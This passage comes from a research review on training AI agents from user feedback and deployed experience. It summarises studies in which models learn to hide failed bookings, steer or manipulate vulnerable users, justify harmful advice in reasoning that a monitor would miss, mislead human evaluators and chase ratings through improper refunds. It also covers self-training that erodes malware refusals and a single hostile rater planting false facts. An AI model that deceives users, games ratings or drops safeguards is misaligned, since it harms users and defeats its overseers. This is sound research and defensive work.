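Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to prevent these behaviors, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. Williams and colleagues tested this with two public datasets that compare better and worse answers, treating the better ones as thumbs up and the worse ones as thumbs down. A likely reason it helped so little is that these datasets contain different conversations from the ones where the model learned to manipulate. A model can learn from a safety dataset to refuse an insulting request and still tell a gambler to keep playing. In the earlier calculation, clean reference data limited false booking reports because it covered the same failed bookings.

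The other remedy was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before each update. In one version the judge followed a general instruction, and in another a long list of principles. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations that scored above 2. A fourth version used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

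In the booking setting, the judge's instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's replies and that hiding an error counted as deception. With the judge in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned being worried about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the model planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and its plan didn't mention the failure. This is arguably worse for the builders than a false claim of success, because a user who gives up on Bali may never find out that anything went wrong.

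The judge failed for two reasons. In booking and action advice, it missed much of the subtle steering, which stayed in the training data. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, yet the model still became seriously harmful. The filtering formula doesn't predict this because it treats each behaviour separately, whereas a neural network also generalises. If slightly more encouraging answers always do better than slightly less encouraging ones, the model may become more encouraging than any example in its data. KTO's bad examples may add to the problem, because the judge removes harmful answers that users liked but can leave in careful answers that users disliked, as examples of what to avoid.

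Standard tests often failed to reveal the change. The team ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. Scores worsened a little for the politics model and for the therapy model trained only with susceptible users. They didn't change for the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users. The action-advice model became less sycophantic on the tests even as its advice got worse. The test questions contain none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Safety data made the tests less reliable, since it improved the therapy model's scores without removing the harm.

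Reading the model's reasoning would have helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to think in writing before it answered, it usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the model was given notes saying that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. It recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually arguing that the doctors were wrong. Training had never included written reasoning, so the model had not learned these arguments directly. A monitor that looks for openly stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

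Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights also became more harmful in the same settings, although the team spent less effort tuning their training. The result is therefore not specific to Llama. But both families date from 2024, and the largest model is small compared with the ones that companies now deploy.

### Were the users too easy to fool?

An obvious objection is that deception earned good ratings because of how the experiment was set up. Language models played the users and were instructed to like the wrong things. Every booking failed, and the agent's instructions stated that users wouldn't know about an error unless the agent told them.

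Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They argue that the simulated feedback has to be realistic only for a small minority of users, because the model learns to identify them. Some real people want approval for a bad decision, rate an answer before its effects appear or can't see what an agent did. The reply is most convincing for bookings, where the experiment needs only users who dislike bad news and can't check it. It is weaker for therapy talk, because the test with 2% of such users gave unusually clear cues, and weaker still for action advice, where the harmful choice always turned out well.

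Some evidence suggests that real users reward similar conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This supports the assumption about ratings, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from them. People may also rate these conversations highly for other reasons, such as relief at being able to talk about a problem.

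Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that training can teach models to mislead real people. RLHF is the classic recipe, which uses a reward model instead of live ratings. Wen and Zhong's team trained one 7-billion-weight model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers the models gave before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer, programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgments.

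| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their misjudgments. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less.

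Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later challenged this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected its code and found that it had cut the reading passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could favour only answers that sounded correct. The policy model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

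Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model with the full passages, using the reward model based on chat preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human study or the other reading experiment, and their objections to the programming experiment are milder. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, which could explain some of the effect but probably not all of it.

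Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies also shorten their inputs, and that real evaluators have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, but the original paper didn't mention that the reward models lacked the passages, and it presented the setup as standard practice.

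The study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward computed without access to the facts, but no longer that this happens in a well-built system with paid annotators. The first result may matter more for agents in use, because a user whose booking failed can't check the facts either. The comparison isn't exact, since the booking agent has access to the truth and Wen and colleagues' reading model usually didn't. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user feedback can teach a model to mislead, and note that this has already happened in live products. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 is the best-known case.

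### When larger models do better, and when they do worse

The most direct follow-up had more mixed results. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights in every setting except booking. Half the users were susceptible. They measured harm by how much worse a model treated susceptible users than the others.

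In therapy talk, larger models learned to exploit susceptible users less. The rank correlation between model size and harm was −0.84 (the possible range is −1 to 1). In the other two settings, larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 for action advice and 0.72 for politics.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Once they told the model that it was a therapist, harm no longer increased with model size. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also added explicit notes about vulnerability and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing when someone wants to be told yes.

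Safety training mattered more than size. Two 7-billion-weight models without it became about as harmful in therapy talk as the smallest chat models. But models that behaved well before feedback training didn't always do so afterwards. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, all began therapy talk with no gap between the groups, yet the smallest ended up worse than two even smaller models. Of seven existing safety tests, only the sycophancy test predicted the harm well, and only in action advice.

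The training method may explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which here compared five answers to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforced answers the model already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated conversations out of 160, which could easily include one with an unusual harmful answer. A company that selects its best-rated conversations from millions would be closer to the method of Williams and colleagues.

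The models also had a harmless way to please the simulated users, because answers that asked the user a question got better ratings in therapy talk and action advice. The harm scores came from another language model but are fairly trustworthy as a ranking. On 150 answers, that model agreed with three human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another, though it rated the advice less harmful than they did. The simulated ratings used for training are less certain, because a second language model often disagreed with them.

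### Later ratings and other rewards

If users approve too early, builders can ask for their feedback later instead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 got 0.8.

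When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their average utility fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. In the other version, customers gave a rating only after a language model had simulated the results of their purchase, and both satisfaction and utility rose. The assistant had nothing to gain from false claims, because the simulated results depended on the product, not on what the assistant had said about it. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained on later ratings also gave people better results and left them more satisfied.

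General tests of truthfulness detected the damage from immediate ratings, unlike the tests in the 2024 experiment, possibly because the shopping assistant had no small group to target and so learned to make false claims generally. Later ratings suit this task well because the customer's requirements never change and the outcome makes it obvious whether the assistant's claims were true. They would help less with the traveller who gave up on Bali and never learned that the search had failed.

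Rewards other than ratings can have the same effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models rewarded for changing someone's beliefs. Rewarding only the size of the change made misaligned behaviour much more common, because it favoured any strategy that worked, honest or not. The most successful remedy combined explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also took into account how the model persuaded. It made even small models better behaved and more persuasive. Such a reward still depends on detecting bad strategies, though, and in the booking experiment the judge model often missed subtle steering.

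## Experiments on what repeated updates erode

Training an agent on feedback from use can damage it even when no user is being manipulated and every score is correct. An airline agent that learns from thousands of bookings may get better at bookings but worse at other things its builders no longer check.

### Why new training overwrites old abilities

A language model uses many of the same weights to book flights, write Python and refuse dangerous requests. If this week's training data are all about bookings, the gradient shows how to change each weight to improve bookings, but not how that change will affect the model's Python. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyses the extreme case, where training on new data continues until it converges, in a simplified model that learns facts. The model loses the earlier facts because the new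 data alone determine what it knows.

Second-stage training normally stops long before that point, and how much a model forgets depends heavily on where its training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings. They trained some versions by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested every version on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction-following.

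With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly moved as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning they fell substantially, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the *new* task had moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

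For the language models, a curve fitted to this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a toy experiment with images of digits, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

The toy experiment also shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less. The network has to recognise even numbers, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. Suppose it sees a 4 and begins with a probability of 60% for "4", 20% for "8" and 20% for "9". Reinforcement learning only has to get rid of the 9, which leaves 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". A supervised dataset might happen to label every even number "8". That is equally correct, but the network has to give up its favourite answer to match it. The divergence from the starting model is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. (These two figures take the divergence in the opposite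 direction, which predicted forgetting nearly as well and stays finite when an answer's probability drops to zero.)

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Discarding the current model's failed attempts gives the distribution closest to it, in this second direction, among all those that always succeed. Filtered imitation should therefore share the advantage of reinforcement learning, and in their chemistry experiment it did. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. So the benefit comes from training on the model's own attempts, and learning what to avoid contributes little.

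This is good news for second stages like Cognitive Kernel's, which trained on the model's own successful attempts. But a small change in behaviour can still be a bad one, such as when an agent begins to lie only about failed bookings.

### Retention in systems that learn from use

Dong and colleagues tested whether their 1.7-billion-weight model still followed general instructions after learning Frozen Lake in two rounds of 20 updates. When the model wrote its own training answers, its instruction-following score stayed close to the starting level. When the teacher wrote them, the score clearly declined, and the model also did worse at the game. The source of the answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions also measured the divergence in opposite directions. The experiment was also short, with only 40 updates for a system meant to learn indefinitely.

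Fallah and colleagues ran a narrower test, measuring how far their agent ended up below its best score on each of the first four groups of attacks. The average drop was 4.2 percentage points with self-distillation, 5.4 with PPO and 8.3 with REINFORCE++. It was 8.9 when the agent's weights were left alone and past feedback was put in its prompt, so REINFORCE++ had no clear advantage over not updating the weights. All four figures probably overstate forgetting a little, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. The earlier groups tested the same skill as the later ones, so the experiment can't show whether the agent became worse at unrelated work.

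More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning protects against forgetting less than these results imply. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tests models that read images and text on a sequence of recent, unfamiliar tasks that leave plenty to learn. The models forgot severely across the reinforcement learning methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. On-policy training needs to change a model only slightly if it can nearly do a task already, but an unfamiliar task may require a large change by any method. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning on data from older checkpoints, which is often what the builders of a deployed agent have.

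### Replaying old data and limiting change

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. If the old data is no longer available, the model can generate examples before the new training starts. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model with 2 million weights learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition with three-digit inputs, one task after another. Replay could preserve its earlier skills completely, even when the model had generated all the replayed examples.

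In more realistic tests, the best results came from penalizing the model whenever its predictions on old examples moved away from what they had been. Training on the old examples again worked almost as well. The experiments combined a strong penalty with a low learning rate to keep forgetting low, and both would normally slow the learning of new tasks. Replaying old examples also adds computation to every update.

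Reinforcement learning often penalises a model for moving away from an earlier model, but the penalty is usually measured on the task in training, so it protects only behaviour on that task. *RL Forgets!* identifies this as a mismatch, since the loss of old abilities depends on how the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks. The paper proposes a method that uses the movement of each weight to estimate how much that weight matters to earlier behaviour, then restricts changes accordingly, with negligible extra computation.

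The experiments tested all of these defences on benchmarks with a known list of earlier tasks. None used an agent with real users, who may rely on abilities that its builders never thought to list.

### Self-training makes models less safe

Refusing a dangerous request is also a learned behaviour, so training on other things can weaken it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after they had trained themselves with Absolute Zero. In this method, the model invents programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and gets a reward when running the code confirms its answer. The training data contain nothing openly harmful.

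| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refused to write malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these drops, because every model got worse on every test and SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests. HarmBench is weaker evidence, since it has only 400 requests and the smallest drop in its column amounts to 18 answers. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training with the two smaller models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. All the models started with low scores and refused far less than a finished assistant would,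 so an assistant with thorough safety training might lose more or less than they did.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, an agent with 7 billion weights that operates a computer and chooses new training tasks based on its recent failures. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after. For example, the trained agent carried out a request it had previously refused, which was to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

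Some of the increase may reflect greater skill instead of less caution. In another example, the trained agent clicked a button on a phishing site. The original agent had avoided this only because it got stuck after clicking the text box. Users are in more danger either way, but the remedies differ. Adding the old safety examples back into training may help an agent that has lost a refusal, but an agent that has become competent enough to cause harm has to learn caution for the first time.

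As a remedy, Shao and colleagues gave the smallest Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training after its self-training. Its rate of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering almost three quarters of the loss. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that good behaviour eroded quickly as agents learned from their own experience, and that current reinforcement learning methods for alignment gave only limited protection.

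### Memory can do it too

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its weights stay frozen. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a programming agent built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down the strategies that worked. With those notes in its prompt, the share of malware requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and lowered the share carried out successfully to 13.1%.

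*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful requests to a web agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% of the requests, up from 17%, and GPT-4o carried out 50%, up from 37%. The other five models got worse by 11 to 14 points. All seven also got worse on a test with household tasks.

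To test whether a longer prompt was distracting the models from their safety instructions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with system instructions of equal length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with continuously updated memories and 38% with the substitute instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible. Memories record how to get things done and seldom contain a good reason to stop, and giving GPT-4o more of them at a time made it less safe. On the household test, however, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases occurred mainly because a memory had helped the agent format its output correctly. As with the phishing site, the agent had previously lacked the skill to do harm.

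Zhao and colleagues then added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Records of refusals kept the rate of harm down, but the agent also began refusing harmless requests and completed noticeably fewer of them.

An agent can also learn from its memory to chase ratings. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, and the agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. In a separate test with hand-written histories of this kind, seven leading models acted against the interests of the customer or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

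Changes to the software around a model can have similar effects. When Shao and colleagues let a system optimise its own procedure for programming tasks, the resulting procedure was to write three answers and choose the best. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step favoured detailed answers, including detailed malware. Adding a safety reminder at that step raised refusals only to 13.1%. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools acted insecurely in 65.5% of cases. There is no earlier score to compare this with, so it shows poor judgment about security but not a decline.

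Shao and colleagues recommend testing every changed component for safety before it goes live and keeping an earlier version to return to, but they didn't measure how well this works as a routine. Encouragingly, ordinary safety tests detected most of these losses, whereas such tests often missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues studied. Each update needs a full set of tests, which is a considerable burden if an agent updates many times a day. As with the remedies for forgetting, the evidence for the fixes in both studies comes from benchmarks and simulations without real users.

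### What one hostile user can do

The experiments so far used sincere feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a single dishonest user could change a model for everyone. This user can send messages and rate the replies, but can't write the replies or reach the training system. To imitate this, the researchers built a dataset of 2,000 rated answers, with a tenth of the ratings from the dishonest user, and used it to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, with KTO.

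Zephyr chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The trained model also chose insecure code in 53% of two-option questions, which is about what guessing would give. More worryingly, 60% of its answers to open programming requests contained the security flaw.

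False facts were much harder to plant in open answers. With thousands of training examples, the model usually went back to the facts it had learned earlier. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts what it has learned. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they report smaller effects of about 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers.

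Adding ordinary feedback didn't solve the problem. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time. Ratings of recipes or essays provide no evidence against a false claim about the stock market, and a single user can supply nearly all the ratings on a subject that hardly anyone else asks about. Still, a large company collects far more than 10,000 ratings, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that companies may already use.

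Routine testing would probably miss the damage, because scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same in all these experiments. Testing the planted claim would reveal the damage, but the builders would have to know which claim to test.

One possible defence is to give less weight to unreliable raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests this on Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. The researchers corrupted the votes of 1,000 of the 172,780 active raters, so that they voted by political side, voted at random or always approved. The method gave these raters an average weight of 0.475, compared with 1.001 for the others. The experiment didn't involve training a language model, but if similar weights applied to Hillel and colleagues' data, 200 hostile ratings would count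 as 95, close to the 100 or so that were enough to plant false news. An attacker could also keep a higher weight by rating honestly most of the time.

A strict limit on the number of ratings per account would further reduce a single user's influence, though it would do less against someone with many accounts. Limits also hurt honest users. A rule that discounts unusual feedback will discount both an attacker who is the only one to praise a false claim and a customer who is the only one to report a rare booking fault, because the two look much alike.

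Other defences change the training itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences, whereas earlier methods for fixed datasets mostly dealt with random errors. But Hillel and colleagues' attacker adds new examples about a subject the attacker chooses, so there may be no correct preference to restore.

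*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tests a defence against harmful examples in fine-tuning data. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model learned to classify the sentiment of short texts while harmful examples made up between 5% and 50% of the data. With the defence, measures of harm stayed roughly constant across that range, but accuracy was a few points lower than with the best alternative. This is the strongest measured protection here, but it guards against harmful answers in general, and a false claim about share prices can look harmless. Neither this defence nor the weighting of raters has been tried on an agent that learns from real users' ratings.

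## Training on records of real conversations

Unlike simulated users, whose goals are set by their instructions, real people change their minds, remember a requirement halfway through, paste in an error message without comment, or just leave. Researchers can study this behaviour in public collections of chats. Most of the work below uses WildChat, which contains more than a million conversations. Its builders gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their chat logs.

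Training on records of real conversations has two drawbacks. Other models wrote most of the replies, so a user's complaint may concern a mistake that the new model would never make. Researchers also can't ask the original users whether the trained model's answers are better, so they have to rely on a benchmark or a judge model.

### The next message as a teacher

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on users' follow-up messages. Like OpenClaw-RL, their method uses self-distillation, but it doesn't need a judge model to vote or write hints.

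Each training example consists of the conversation so far $x$, the recorded reply $y$ and the user's next message $o$. For each token of the reply, the model first computes the probability $p_i$ that it would have written that token itself. The software then adds the next message to the prompt, with a note to use it as guidance, and the same model computes a new probability $q_i$. The token's advantage is the change on a logarithmic scale:

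$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In one example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer is more than one word. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, and the complaint lowers this to 3%. The comma's advantage is then log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 80%, its advantage is about +0.13. Training therefore makes the model much less likely to continue after "YES", but only slightly more likely to say "YES" in the first place.

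The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of logs, and the bar means that the second set of probabilities stays fixed during the update. If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the two sets should be nearly identical and the model should learn almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for a small set of exchanges and found roughly this pattern. For example, the advantages were close to zero when a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4.

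In live use, the method would train a model on its own replies, but the WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The usual correction for such off-policy data requires the probabilities those models gave to each token, which the logs don't contain. The objective above is therefore a biased approximation.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method raises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model follows Bayes' rule and treats the next message as evidence about which reply came before it. In the water example, the complaint is much more likely after the long answer than after a bare "YES", so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable, the opposite of the intended effect. The method presumably works because the prompt presents the message as guidance and the model has learned to follow instructions. The proof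 is therefore a weak reason to trust the method, and the experiments matter more.

### What improved

The main training data was WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision. About 6,000 of them ended after one reply, and the other 14,000 supplied around 50,000 examples. For comparison, the team also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random. The table gives its scores in percent.

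| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0: general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval: instructions a program can check | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2: mathematics and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2: creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

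Training on selected conversations raised all five scores a little. With random conversations, the gains mostly shrank to half or less, and two scores fell slightly. The results table has no error margins, so changes of half a point may be noise. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but dropped from 9.0% to 7.8% in mathematics and programming. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, gained no more than 1.8 points on any test.

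Copying the recorded replies can't explain these gains. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9%, because it was already better than the older models it was imitating. The experiments lack a control in which the follow-ups come from the wrong conversations. This control would be useful because Che and colleagues found that agents could benefit from training on mismatched observations.

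There is fairly good evidence that this training doesn't make models forget general knowledge. On three further tests, of common misconceptions, everyday reasoning and common sense, Qwen3-8B's scores changed by less than their standard errors. None of the reported tests measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, or whether it encourages a gambler to keep playing. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward misleading or forbidden answers, and that their method can't distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones.

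### How often people give feedback

A team led by Meta researchers had already tried WildChat as training data. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. Excluding the first message of each conversation, about 55% were new requests, 36% asked again with feedback, 7% repeated the request with nothing added, and fewer than 2% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% asked again with feedback.

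Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read a much smaller sample themselves and found feedback even more often. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These conversations were long, with about six annotated messages each, which probably explains much of the difference. People who get what they want tend to stop writing, so long conversations come disproportionately from people having trouble.

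Even careful readers don't always agree on what counts as feedback. Two annotators had a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact kind. GPT-4o-mini did far worse. In full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the same table reports a higher accuracy for sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback than for detecting feedback. This is odd, since a model that sorts a message correctly has also correctly judged whether it contains feedback. A current model would probably do better.

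Users rarely praise a model, and some of their praise is misleading as a training signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users often praise a model for going along with something it should have refused. This was especially clear in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare and test models. Training on praised replies would reinforce this behaviour. Complaints look safer in this respect, since refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

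### Where feedback helped and where it hurt

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is worth learning from. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to requests that had led to complaints, either after reading the complaint or from scratch. The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models on 20,000 such replies and compared them with models trained on new replies to random requests. They also tried KTO, which uses only whether the feedback was good or bad. These are the results with WildChat data:

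| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good or bad feedback (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

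Including the complaints helped on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short questions written by people. WildBench uses longer and more detailed requests from real users. Training on replies written with the complaint gave worse results on WildBench than training on replies written without it, and lowered Vicuna's score below its starting point. The WildBench pattern was the same with LMSYS data.

A likely reason is that a follow-up often contains information the first message didn't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Training would pair the rewritten, vegan recipe with a request that didn't mention veganism, so the model could learn only to guess. Guessing what people usually add may improve the answer to a short, vague question,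 but with a long, precise one it leads the model away from the instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. This kind of feedback is common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check whether each piece of real criticism would apply to everyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed.

Jin and colleagues deal with this by adding a *persona* to the prompt, a short summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. The model can then learn to give vegan recipes to this user instead of to everyone. They replaced the recorded replies with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they wanted to train, so a complaint about the original reply may not fit the new one. They then had Llama revise each reply in light of the complaint and used DPO to train it to prefer the revision.

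OpenAI's o3 model chose between Llama's replies and ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A version trained on replies it had rewritten from scratch, without seeing the complaints, won 46.3%, so about 14 points of the roughly 20-point gain didn't depend on the complaints. On AlpacaEval, seeing the complaints made almost no difference (35.2% compared with 34.7%).

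Filtering mattered more. A reward model trained on other data discarded any revision it scored below the original, and a second filter removed poor examples. The gain on the user test was 23.4 points with both filters and 2.5 without them, so much of the gain may have come from the reward model. A second method, which used no complaints, supports this. The reward model used the persona to pick the best and worst of 64 replies to a request, and training on these pairs gave 51.3% on the user test and 77.9% on AlpacaEval. Without the persona, the scores were 47.9% and 77.0%.

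Ten human participants also preferred the trained models to the original Llama in about 73% of comparisons. This supports the overall result, but a comparison with the original model doesn't show how much the users' feedback contributed.

### Why the studies disagree

A model learns different things from the same complaint under each method. When Liu and colleagues fine-tune a model on a rewritten reply, it learns every word of the new text, including changes the user never asked for. Self-distillation keeps the old reply and mostly changes the probabilities of the tokens relevant to the complaint. The model can still learn to guess what users want, since a request for a vegan recipe would lower the probability of parmesan, but it has less opportunity to learn unrelated changes.

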